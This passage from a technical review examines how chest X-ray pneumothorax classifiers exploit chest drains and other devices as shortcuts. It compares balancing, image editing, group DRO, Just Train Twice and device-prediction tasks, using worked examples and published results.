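Balancing on drains removes the link between disease and drains, but other cues can still predict the disease. Suppose that, within each drain group, 60% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones have ECG wires. After balancing, the wires are still twice as common in diseased patients, which gives them a likelihood ratio of 2. The faint line in the lung has the same ratio, but the wires are probably easier to see.

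Fel and colleagues found such cues by splitting RAD-DINO's output into many separate features. They kept the 120 that best distinguished their pneumothorax images from the rest and had a language model judge what each one responded to. It rated 38 as strong candidates for shortcuts, including features that responded to drains, ECG leads, image borders and the printed text that marks a radiograph as portable (taken at the bedside). These features came from the training set in which every diseased patient had a drain, so some may simply reflect how sick patients with drains are.

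Fel and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the suspect features, and some of these did better than classifiers trained on balanced data. Balancing may have left other cues usable. However, penalizing only the tube-like features worked about as well, so the penalty may instead have helped with drains that vary in position and direction.

A developer could balance on more labels, but the number of groups doubles with each added label. Disease, drain, ECG wires and portable imaging make 16 groups, some of which will have almost no images. In *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) propose first identifying which available labels act as shortcuts, and then training a model that is robust to those.

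Severity is harder to balance because it also affects how patients are imaged and which devices they have. Xing and colleagues point out that a patient with a severe effusion is less mobile and so more likely to have an AP image taken lying down. Severe illness also brings more monitoring and more lines. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) illustrates how much a patient's situation can matter. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.879 on a standard test set, 0.857 after reweighting for clinical context, and 0.722 when patients were matched on that context. Matched patients may be harder to tell apart, so not all of the drop can be taken as evidence of shortcuts, but balancing on drains would not address whatever part does come from them.

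Finally, a drained pneumothorax looks different from an undrained one because a working drain removes air and may leave only a thin rim. Balancing makes the groups equal in size but doesn't remove this difference, so the network's interpretation of the lungs can still depend on the drain. Suppose that a faint line has a likelihood ratio of 2 in undrained patients but 4 in drained ones, because thin rims are more typical of treated disease. Although the drain alone doesn't predict disease in perfectly balanced data, the best possible scores for the same line are 67% without a drain and 80% with one.

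### Adding edited images

When the rare groups are too small, a developer can try to enlarge them by editing images. Removing the drain from a radiograph with pneumothorax adds an image to the diseased group without drains, and adding a drain to a healthy radiograph adds one to the healthy group with drains. In the worked example, making 100 edits of each kind and keeping the originals would bring all four groups to 150 images. Oversampling reaches the same size by showing the same 50 patients three times, whereas editing adds lungs from 100 other patients. Editing also produces pairs of images that show the same lungs with and without a drain, and the classifier should give both images in a pair the same score.

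The editor may have learned the shortcut too. *RadEdit* (2023) gives an example of an editor that was prompted to remove a pneumothorax and also removed the chest drain. A developer who wanted an image with a drain but no pneumothorax would get one with neither, and would put it in the wrong group. *RadEdit* avoids this with masks that mark the area to change and the drain to preserve, but these masks must be drawn by hand or generated automatically.

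#### RoentMod

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains from edited training images. The program takes a radiograph and a short text prompt such as "edema" (fluid in the lungs). It adds a limited amount of noise to a compressed version of the image, then removes the noise step by step while steering the result toward the prompt. The noise leaves some of the original image intact, so the edited image keeps most of the patient's anatomy. To process the prompt and remove the noise, the program uses parts of RoentGen, an image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, without further training.

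A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings that the team kept, the readers saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of images. They had no real images for comparison, which may have made them lenient. An enlarged heart also appeared in at least 35% of the images edited for each of the other findings, so the editing itself introduced correlations.

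To create training images, the team used RoentGen to generate 10,000 normal chest radiographs and RoentMod to add each of eight findings to each of them, twice. They combined 136,000 of the resulting images with real ones from 20,000 ChestX-ray14 patients and trained a single network on several findings at once. If a prompt tended to add a second finding, the team labeled that finding with the share of such images in which the readers had seen it. For example, an image edited to show edema would be labeled as 92% likely to show an enlarged heart.

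The table compares the AUROC of an existing network trained only on real ChestX-ray14 images (before the arrow) with that of the new network (after it):

| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
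| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | not tested |
| Mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

Gains on ChestX-ray14, the internal test, ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, five of the six findings improved, by 0.01 to 0.11. The MIMIC-CXR results are less of an external test because RoentGen was trained on those images. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of editing, since other developers trained the older network with their own settings and split the patients differently.

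None of this evidence concerns devices, because RoentMod added only diseases, and pneumothorax was not among the six findings. It addressed a different shortcut, in which models treat one disease as a sign of another. For example, adding a mass to a normal radiograph raised existing models' scores for unrelated findings. Training on edited images largely stopped this, but it also caused what Cooke and colleagues call a slight "reverse" shortcut. Each edited image had only one added finding, and the network learned to underestimate a finding when another was present. Editing for devices could cause a similar problem if, for instance, most of the added images showed disease without a drain.

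#### Editing the devices themselves

Several programs can now add devices to chest radiographs or remove them. Early ones had purposes other than balancing training data. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) edited shortcuts such as pacemakers to measure how much a classifier relied on them, and *DeCoDEx* (2024) used a device detector to keep edits away from devices.

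*PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) uses an image editor, adapted to CheXpert, that adds or removes devices and diseases in response to a text prompt. Adding the editor's images to a classifier's training data raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.88 for pleural effusion and from 0.87 to 0.90 for an enlarged heart. Accuracy at detecting devices also rose, from 0.86 to 0.88. Because these figures cover all test patients together, they do not show whether the classifier stopped using devices or just became better at everything.

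Xing and colleagues tested the idea more directly in an experiment on X-ray views, by editing the shortcut itself and then measuring the classifier's dependence on it. In the most biased setting, 59% of predictions flipped when the view was changed. Adding view-edited images to the training data cut this to 12%, compared with 47% for oversampling. AUROC on the edited test images was 0.68 with the added images, 0.58 with oversampling and 0.53 with neither. The team used one version of its generator for training and another for testing, so that the classifier couldn't score well merely by fitting the output of a single generator. However, the two versions are closely related, and on real test images the edited training data gave no clear advantage over oversampling.

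Drains could be harder to edit than views. Xing and colleagues also used their generator to remove devices from images in BRAX, another collection of chest radiographs. A device classifier detected the intended change in only 73% of cases, though some of the errors were the classifier's own. The team did not train a disease classifier on the edited images. None of these studies has shown that adding or removing devices in training images makes a classifier rely less on them.

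*PCXR-Copilot* removes devices from images by locating them and filling in the area behind them, but this sometimes left traces, particularly around thin structures and where several devices overlapped in the lungs. If a developer removes drains only from diseased patients' images, a model can learn to use those traces as a sign of disease. Removing drains from healthy patients' images too, and passing some images through the editor without requesting a change, should make the traces less informative. Neither step makes a treated pneumothorax look like an untreated one, so an edited image is still a weaker substitute for a real image of a patient who has not yet had a drain.

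## Minimizing the worst group's loss

Balancing gives each of the four groups a fixed weight before training, usually a quarter. But some groups are harder to learn than others, so a quarter may be too little for untreated pneumothoraces and too much for healthy patients without a drain. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training, increasing them for groups with a high loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the algorithm described here.

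### The objective and one update

Where standard training minimizes the average loss, group DRO minimizes the largest of the four group averages:

minimize over θ: max over *g* of *L_g*(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and *L_g* for the average loss in group *g*. The pure drain rule does very badly on this objective because it is wrong on every misaligned image. A classifier that used only the lungs and did moderately well in all four groups would do better.

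An obvious way to train would be to find the worst group at each step and work on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues saw instability with an earlier algorithm of this kind. Theirs keeps a weight *q_g* for every group, with the four weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the current loss on images from each group.
2. Multiply each *q_g* by exp(η × loss_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
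3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, Σ *q_g L_g*.

Here is one update of the weights with η = 1, for a network that relies on drains:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax with drain | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.46 | 0.35 |
| Healthy with drain | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.23 | 0.31 |
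| Healthy, no drain | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.17 |

Because the old weights are equal, each new weight is exp(loss) divided by the column's total of 7.13. In the worked example of 400 images, one untreated pneumothorax now counts about six times as much as one treated pneumothorax, compared with three times under balancing.

If the losses never changed, ten such updates would put 73% of the weight on untreated pneumothoraces and 27% on healthy patients with a drain, with almost nothing left for the aligned groups. In practice, the weights shift back as the network improves on misaligned images and gets worse on aligned ones. Ideally, training settles where every group that still has weight has the same loss.

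The score can depend on the drain even when the groups' losses are equal. With the new weights in the table, disease accounts for two-thirds of the weight among patients without a drain but only about a third among those with one. A network that fitted those weights would treat a *missing* drain as evidence of disease. The patient with the faint line near the edge of the lung would score 80% without a drain and 52% with one. This reversal tends to correct itself because it raises the loss in the aligned groups. But some of it can remain if untreated pneumothoraces are harder to see than treated ones, because the network can then equalize the losses by giving patients without a drain higher scores.

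For models with a convex loss (one without separate local minima), training with some set of fixed group weights would give the same solution as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that this can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as running group DRO. In tests on photographs, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on celebrity faces, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for sampling equally from each group. Group DRO added less than 5% to the running time.

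### Why training must stop short of a perfect fit

As with weighting, group DRO has nothing left to improve once a network fits every training image perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues compared the usual settings with a much stronger penalty on large network weights (1,000 to 10,000 times the default) and with early stopping, which means ending training after a small number of passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images:

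| Setting | Birds, standard training | Birds, group DRO | Faces, standard training | Faces, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under the usual settings, group DRO and standard training both fitted the training images almost perfectly, and on faces group DRO did no better than standard training. The stronger penalty and early stopping both helped group DRO but hurt standard training. When a network can't fit every image, the average loss is lowest if the errors fall on rare groups. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the worst group's loss instead of the average.

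The right amount of regularization varies. For example, a stronger penalty did not help a language model on a text task, but early stopping did. Developers therefore have to tune regularization on validation images, and a device dataset may have few misaligned ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept the shortcut in their validation sets to imitate this situation and found that the shortage of rare cases made tuning unreliable.

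### Small and mislabeled groups

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) points out that group DRO can still overfit a small group. In the bird experiment with a strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group, which had 56 training images, was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. The drop in the largest group was 1.0 point. A low training loss in a small group therefore poorly predicts how the network will do on new patients.

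Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss before identifying the worst group, where *n_g* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant to tune. With *C* = 2, a group of 50 images gets an extra 0.28 and a group of 150 gets 0.16. The smaller group would then rank as worse even if its training loss were 0.20 and the larger group's were 0.30. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%, but it made little difference on faces. Setting *C* too high favored the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

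Wrong disease labels are a bigger danger because they can make a group look hard when it isn't. In the earlier example, eight healthy, undrained patients with a wrong label join the 50 real untreated cases. If the network gives a probability of 90% to the true state of every patient, the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label) is 0.11 for each correctly labeled image and 2.30 for each of the eight. The untreated group then averages 0.41 and the other three groups 0.11, although the network predicts patients' true state equally well in all four.

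If those losses persisted for ten updates with η = 1, the untreated group would have 87% of the total weight. The network could lower that group's loss only by memorizing the eight images or by raising the disease score of undrained patients in general, which would cause false alarms.

Errors in the device labels usually do the opposite and hide a problem. With the 90% accurate drain detector from the earlier example, a quarter of the images in the supposedly untreated group show a drain. At the losses in the update table, these images would lower the group's average loss from 0.90 to 0.73, so group DRO would increase its weight more slowly. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the method can still work when the groups are imperfect.

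### A test on effusion and medical devices

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried group DRO on real devices. They chose CheXpert images that showed either pleural effusion or a healthy chest, in these numbers:

| | Device visible | No device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleural effusion | 2,600 | 260 |
| Healthy | 350 | 3,456 |

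The odds ratio between device and disease is about 99, compared with 9 in the worked example, so the shortcut is much stronger. The training set, 70% of the images, had only about 180 effusions without a device. Group DRO did better than standard training in both misaligned groups and about equally well in the aligned ones.

Higher accuracy in the misaligned groups suggests that a classifier depends less on devices, but it is indirect evidence. The team therefore also introduced a measure of dependence, the Spurious Correlation Latching Score. It takes three steps to compute:

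1. An image generator edits a patient's radiograph until the disease classifier gives the opposite result, while changing as little of the image as possible. The edited image is called a counterfactual.
2. A separate device detector scores the original and the edited image from 0 to 1.
3. The latching score is the absolute difference, |*d*(*x*) − *d*(*x*′)|, where *d* is the detector, *x* the original and *x*′ the edited image.

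If the classifier relies on devices, the generator can change its prediction from effusion to healthy by erasing the device. The detector's output might then fall from 0.95 to 0.15, for a latching score of 0.80. If the classifier relies on the fluid, the generator has to edit the lower part of the lungs and can leave the device unchanged. The detector's output might then fall only from 0.95 to 0.90, for a score of 0.05.

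The average score was 0.76 with standard training and 0.22 with group DRO. In a parallel experiment with pneumonia images, where the team had added a black dot as the shortcut, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.12. The edits changed both classifiers' outputs by almost the same amount, so weaker edits don't explain the lower scores under group DRO.

The device detector was a weak point, with an AUROC of only 0.82 for devices compared with 1.0 for dots. Random errors push an absolute difference upward, so some of the remaining 0.22 may be noise. The detector may also have responded to the effusion itself. Kumar and colleagues later had this problem in *PRISM*, where a classifier still detected devices after an editor had removed them, probably because devices and effusion often occurred together in the data. That kind of error would make the gap between 0.76 and 0.22 look smaller, because the detector's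 output would fall too little when a device was erased and would fall when fluid was erased, though it should stay the same.

A more serious limitation is that the score depends on the image generator. *DeCoDEx* (2024), by an overlapping team, also tested a standard classifier on CheXpert effusions and devices but made the edits with a different kind of generator. The latching score was 0.20, about the same as the 0.22 Kumar and colleagues found after group DRO. The classifier and the images also differed, but a low score from one generator clearly can't serve as an absolute standard. The fall from 0.76 to 0.22 is good evidence that group DRO changed what the classifier used in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, but it does not measure how much the classifier still depended on devices.

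### A mixed result in a larger dataset

The device experiment in *DeCoDEx* was more than twice as large. The training set had 6,653 images in each aligned group and 665 in each misaligned group, a ratio of about 90:10, and the test set had 1,389 and 138. The team trained classifiers with standard training and with group DRO, then repeated both after adding generated images to the training set. Accuracy in each test group was:

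| Training | Effusion, device | Effusion, no device | Healthy, device | Healthy, no device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 92.7% | 75.2% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Standard, 600 generated images | 92.6% | 76.3% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| Standard, 1,600 generated images | 92.8% | 76.8% | 86.8% | 82.3% |
| Group DRO | 92.7% | 83.4% | 77.3% | 88.4% |
| Group DRO, 600 generated images | 93.2% | 84.7% | 79.0% | 88.4% |
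| Group DRO, 1,600 generated images | 93.5% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 90.1% |

Without generated images, group DRO raised accuracy by 8.2 points for patients with an effusion but no device and lowered it by 7.6 points for healthy patients with a device. Worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, from 75.2% to 77.3%, because a different group became the worst. Average accuracy across these two groups stayed at about 80%.

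The error rates provide little evidence that the classifier relied less on devices overall. Among patients with effusion, the difference in detection rate between those with and without a device shrank from 17.5 points to 9.3. Among healthy patients, the difference in false alarm rate grew from 2.1 points to 11.1. If the classifier had simply stopped using devices, false alarms in healthy patients with a device should have fallen, but they rose.

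#### Why one rare group gained and the other lost

The objective is probably part of the explanation. Effusions without a device had the lowest accuracy under standard training and so probably the highest loss, which would give them the most weight. The loss among healthy patients with a device could then rise to the worst group's level without increasing the objective. This explains some decline, but not why the group ended up 6 points below the other rare group on the test set.

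Both rare groups had 665 training images, so group size can't explain the difference, and the *C*/√*n_g* adjustment would have treated them identically. Healthy patients with a device may be a more varied group or have less reliable labels. CheXpert's device label covers anything from a pacemaker to a breathing tube, and the team's device detector was right for only 79% of this group, compared with 89% to 92% of the others. A network can do well on 665 varied training images and still do poorly on new ones.

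Chance could also explain the two changes. Each amounts to about 11 of 138 test images, and each accuracy has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. *DeCoDEx* reports one figure per group, with no spread across training runs. Repeating the training and reporting AUROC for the misaligned cases would help distinguish a real loss from a shift in the scores around the threshold.

In the same study, an artificial shortcut was much easier to correct. When the shortcut was a black dot in the center of the image, a model with standard training correctly classified only 2.2% of effusions without a dot and 8% of healthy patients with one. Group DRO raised these figures to 61.8% and 56.0%, but accuracy fell by 7 and 12 points in the two groups where the dot matched the diagnosis. Real devices vary in shape and position and were a weaker shortcut to begin with, so group DRO had less room to improve accuracy.

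#### What the generated images added

Like RoentMod, *DeCoDEx* edits a real radiograph by adding noise and then removing it step by step. It steers each step to reduce a combined loss:

λ_c *L*_class + λ_d *L*_det + λ_p *L*_perc

The classifier loss *L*_class pushes the image toward the opposite diagnosis, the detector loss *L*_det keeps the device detector's output unchanged, and the perceptual loss *L*_perc keeps the image similar to the original. The λ values set the balance between them. The program can turn an image of a patient with an effusion and a pacemaker into one from a rare group, healthy patients with pacemakers.

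The detector's result stayed the same in 99% of edited images when the team used the detector loss, compared with 76% without it. When the team added 600 images made without this loss to the training set for group DRO, accuracy among healthy patients fell to 55.9% with a device and 72.0% without one. This may be because some edits added a device to a healthy chest, and the image was then labeled as an effusion for training.

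With the detector loss, 600 generated images improved group DRO's results in the two rare groups by 1.3 and 1.7 points, or about two test patients each. Adding 1,600 images, 90% of them for the rare groups, brought the gains to 3.1 and 2.6 points. All four groups improved, but the changes in the rare groups are well within the margin of error. Results for healthy patients with a device were still 5 points worse than under standard training.

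### Inferring the groups from errors

Group DRO needs a device label for every training image. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) needs these labels only for the validation images. In training, it instead collects the images that a first network gets wrong, called the error set, and gives a second network extra copies of them.

In the ideal case, the first network in the worked example would learn only the drain rule, and its error set would contain exactly the 100 misaligned images. Showing each of them three times would bring all four groups to 150, the same result as oversampling with perfect drain labels.

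Real error sets also include many examples from other groups. In the bird photographs, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data and 19.1% of the error set, which contained 87.5% of them. JTT still helped. On celebrity faces, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO. Across four image and text datasets, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO, but average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

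JTT's results depend heavily on the length of the first stage. On birds, it worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse outside that range. If the network trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions too, which leaves few errors to find. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also warns of this failure.

A related method, CVaR DRO (conditional value at risk), minimizes the average loss over the fraction of images with the highest loss, which it reselects at every step. Its worst-group accuracy on the bird images was only 75.9%, compared with 86.7% for JTT. JTT's fixed error set seems to explain part of this difference. Updating that set every 10 passes lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy to 77.1%. With CVaR DRO, the emphasis kept shifting between the rare group and the others.

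#### Misaligned cases or label errors?

A network that relies on drains has a high loss both on an untreated pneumothorax and on a healthy, undrained patient whom the software has labeled as having pneumothorax. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and the proportion of each depends on how closely drains track disease in the data. Suppose that 5% of the disease labels in the worked example are wrong, at random. Of the 300 aligned images, 15 now look misaligned, alongside 95 real exceptions, so label errors make up 14% of the images the drain rule gets wrong. If 95% of diseased and 5% of healthy patients had a drain, there would be 19 label errors and 19 real exceptions, so half of the extra weight would train the network toward the wrong answer.

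High-loss images are most likely to be misaligned cases when the disease labels are accurate, such cases are fairly common, and the first network stops training after it has learned to use the drain but before it has learned much else. If it trains for longer, its error set will contain more label errors and more pneumothoraces that are hard to see.

Pneumothorax data offer some support for using errors in this way. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (*Automated Identification of Challenging Samples in Medical Imaging for Unbiased AI Model*) used bias amplification, which gives the network an extra trainable variable to absorb its errors, to identify images that are hard to learn. They defined hard cases as images with pneumothorax that scored below 0.25 and images without it that scored above 0.75. The missed pneumothoraces often lacked support devices, while the false alarms had more of them,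 as expected if the network used chest drains as a shortcut. Two radiologists reviewed the images. Li and colleagues did not report whether extra training on the hard cases made a classifier more accurate.

Developers can run the same check on a sample of their own error set. If high-loss pneumothorax images have drains about as often as other pneumothorax images, the error set is not identifying the cases where the shortcut fails. Scoring the sample with a network trained on balanced groups of other patients also helps. A correctly labeled misaligned case should then have a lower loss, while a label error should keep a high one. A very small pneumothorax may also keep a high loss, so a radiologist still has to review the images whose loss stays high.

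### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies provide little evidence on how well group DRO works on real devices. Kina and Petersen found that their own methods outperformed JTT on drains, but they did not test group DRO. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) used artificial shortcuts in CheXpert. Its method fine-tunes a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then trains a second network to match both the disease labels and the teacher's predictions at several depths. This outperformed group-based methods, but the black-dot results in *DeCoDEx* suggest that the same ranking may not hold for drains.

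Delzer and Bender compared group DRO with several other corrections on small image sets with very strong shortcuts. Methods that draw on explanations of a network's decisions generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data, much as *DeCoDEx* does. The comparison may understate how well group DRO works, because they applied it to networks that had already learned the shortcut instead of from the start.

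Neither group DRO nor JTT can help when the training data contain no exceptions to the drain rule, as in the drain experiment by Fel and colleagues. The rule makes no errors on such a set, so JTT would have nothing to repeat, and group DRO would have only the two aligned groups to compare. Fel and colleagues instead labeled images as probably with or without a drain, based on the strength of tube-like features that their language model had picked out. The language model had no drain labels, but the 600 images it helped to label came from a set that the researchers had already balanced by drain status, so the procedure did not entirely avoid using device labels.

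## Adding a device-prediction task

Balancing and group DRO use device labels to decide how much each image counts. Developers can also give the labels to the network as a second thing to predict. The network then has one encoder and two final layers, one for the disease score and one for a device score, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

*L* = *L*_disease + *a* × *L*_device

The constant *a* sets the importance of the device task, and *a* = 0 gives standard training. Each final layer learns only from its own loss, while the encoder learns from both. An image without a device label can still contribute to the disease loss, so a developer can start with device labels for only some of the images.

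A chest drain and a pleural line (the visible edge of a partly collapsed lung) are both thin lines in the same part of the image, and both make pneumothorax more likely. Training a network only on pneumothorax labels therefore does little to make it distinguish them. Adding drain prediction as an extra task is meant to teach it the difference. Seah and colleagues similarly attribute the shortcut partly to training sets that have no separate label for drains. As with balancing, the label has to be specific to drains.

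Adding a device-prediction task may not reduce reliance on devices, because the disease layer uses the same features as the device layer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, point out that nothing prevents a network trained on two tasks from exploiting shortcuts in either one. The device loss trains the encoder to represent the drain clearly, and no term in the total loss penalizes the disease layer for using that information. Cooke and colleagues go further, arguing that training on many tasks encourages shortcuts, because a feature that correlates with several outcomes (such as signs that the patient was lying down) helps predict all of them.

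### A linear example

Suppose the encoder produces two numbers for each image. The first, *l*, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the lung evidence. The second, *d*, is +1 with a drain and −1 without. The disease layer adds them up with weights to get the log-odds of disease:

log-odds = *w_l* × *l* + *w_d* × *d*

In the worked example of 400 images, the odds of disease before looking at the lungs are 3 with a drain and 1/3 without. The best weights are therefore *w_l* = 1 and *w_d* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For the undrained patient with the faint line, *l* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the log-odds are 0.69 − 1.10 = −0.41, which is a 40% probability of disease.

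Now add a device layer with its own two weights. Changing those weights has no effect on the disease loss, and changing *w_l* or *w_d* has no effect on the device loss. The sum is smallest when each part is smallest, so the best disease weights stay the same for any positive *a*:

| Training data | Device task | *w_l* | *w_d* | Faint line, no drain | Faint line, drain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
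| Drain linked to disease | No | 1 | 1.10 | 40% | 86% |
| Drain linked to disease | Yes | 1 | 1.10 | 40% | 86% |
| Balanced | Yes or no | 1 | 0 | 67% | 67% |

Training the encoder as well doesn't change this, provided it can output both numbers. If it could output only one, a large *a* would lead it to output the number for the drain, and the disease layer could do little except predict disease from the drain. The DenseNet-121 that Jabbour and colleagues used outputs 1,024 numbers, so this limit is unlikely to be the problem.

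The extra task could still improve *l*, which a real encoder has to learn. If the encoder starts with a feature that responds to any thin line, the device loss may make it split that feature in two. The classifier would then rank patients better among those with the same drain status. But it would add 1.10 to the log-odds of everyone with a drain and subtract 1.10 from everyone else's.

### Two systems that detect both drains and pneumothorax

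*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues at IBM, 2020) describes a system with several stages. One network first discards images that aren't frontal, and another outlines the lungs so the system can crop the image to them. Three models then detect pneumothorax. One classifies the whole cropped image, one marks the pixels that show pneumothorax, and one classifies four patches from the top and bottom of each lung, where a small pneumothorax is most likely to be. The system combines their results. A separate DenseNet-121 detects chest tubes in the uncropped image.

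The test set had 1,962 images, including 156 pneumothoraces with a tube and 39 without. The AUROCs were:

| Pneumothorax model | All images | With tube | Without tube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXNet, for comparison | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Whole image | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Patches | 0.932 | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| Pixel marking | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| All three combined | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.948 |

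In every row, the figure for all images matches an 80:20 weighted average of the other two, the same ratio as pneumothorax images with and without tubes. This would be expected if both columns used the same healthy images. In that case, a model that relied on tubes should show a gap between the two columns, as CheXNet does.

The tube classifier can't explain the combined system's small gap. It has its own encoder, so learning to find tubes did not change what the pneumothorax models learned. Better training data is a more likely explanation. Graf and colleagues used 25,173 images from several private sites, with labels from report sentences that people had sorted by hand, and tubes may have been less closely associated with pneumothorax in those images than in ChestX-ray14. Pixel-level outlines may also have helped. Cropping to the lungs alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the patch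 model used even less of the image and still had a gap of 0.068. The figures in the last column have a margin of error of about 0.05 because there were only 39 untreated cases.

The commercial classifier that Seah and colleagues tested is closer to this design because its developers trained it to detect 124 findings, including drains. For simple pneumothorax, which does not push the heart and windpipe to one side, its AUROC was 0.981 on the whole test set and 0.986 among patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, which does push them aside and is more dangerous, the AUROCs were 0.997 and 0.998.

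About 61% of the patients with simple pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 7% of the others. Reliance on drains can affect the results for the whole set but not those for the undrained patients, so a classifier that relied on drains would be expected to do better on the whole set. This classifier did very slightly worse, which is evidence against heavy reliance on drains, although scores so close to 1 leave little room for a difference.

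It is much less clear whether the drain label produced this result, because there was no comparison model without it. The closest thing to a control is patient position, the only subgroup feature that the classifier had not learned to label. AUROC for simple pneumothorax fell most among patients who were not upright, to 0.968. Seah and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence that comprehensive labeling helps, but they also note that a pneumothorax is harder to see in these patients. The drop is also small enough to be due to chance. Apart from the drain label, possible explanations for the overall result are that the classifier was very accurate to begin with and that the test images came from the same population as the training images.

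### Models trained on CheXpert's 14 labels

"Support Devices" is one of the 14 labels in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so many developers have added a device-prediction task without intending it to reduce reliance on devices. If the extra task were enough, models trained on these labels should not use devices as a shortcut.

Some evidence suggests that they aren't. MedCLIP was trained on both collections, as Pedersen and colleagues describe, and was among the models that detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains. It is an imperfect test case because it was trained to match images to text and has no separate output for each label. Cooke and colleagues' tests with edited images also suggest that giving each disease its own output doesn't stop one finding from raising the scores for others.

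Jabbour and colleagues tried 14-label training with a real device, the pacemaker. They pretrained a network on all the labels in both collections, then trained it to detect heart failure in patients from one hospital. In that training set, everyone with heart failure had a pacemaker and nobody else did. On a test set without this link, the network had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.55 for a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

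The 14 labels seem to have helped, but the pacemaker may have had little to do with that. In a separate comparison, networks trained with the pacemaker link did no worse than networks trained without it, so there was no measurable harm to repair. The training set had only about 40 patients with heart failure, which gives an obvious advantage to a network already trained on hundreds of thousands of chest radiographs.

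### Changing the strength of the second task

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, come closest to isolating the effect of a second task, although they used age prediction rather than device prediction. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion in ChestX-ray14 and scaled the age task's influence on the encoder by 25 different factors, with five training runs for each. Positive factors made the encoder represent age more clearly, and negative ones (gradient reversal) did the opposite. They measured this by freezing each encoder and training a new linear layer to predict age from its features.

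On the original data, representing age more clearly made no noticeable difference to the AUROC for effusion. The team then created two more training sets by removing selected images. In the biased set, patients with effusion were 11 years older on average than the rest, and in the balanced set, the ages roughly matched. After biased training, the networks that represented age more clearly tended to have error rates that varied more with age (a rank correlation of 0.67). After balanced training, there was no significant relationship.

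The correlation covers the whole range from reversal to strong age prediction, so it doesn't prove that adding an age task is worse than leaving it out. A more informative comparison includes only networks from which age could be read about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. Among these networks, reliance on age information depended on the training data, just as *w_d* does in the linear example.

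If devices behave like age, adding a device-prediction task should do little harm when the training data is balanced, but it would not stop the model from relying on drains when they predict disease in that data.

### Studies from 2026

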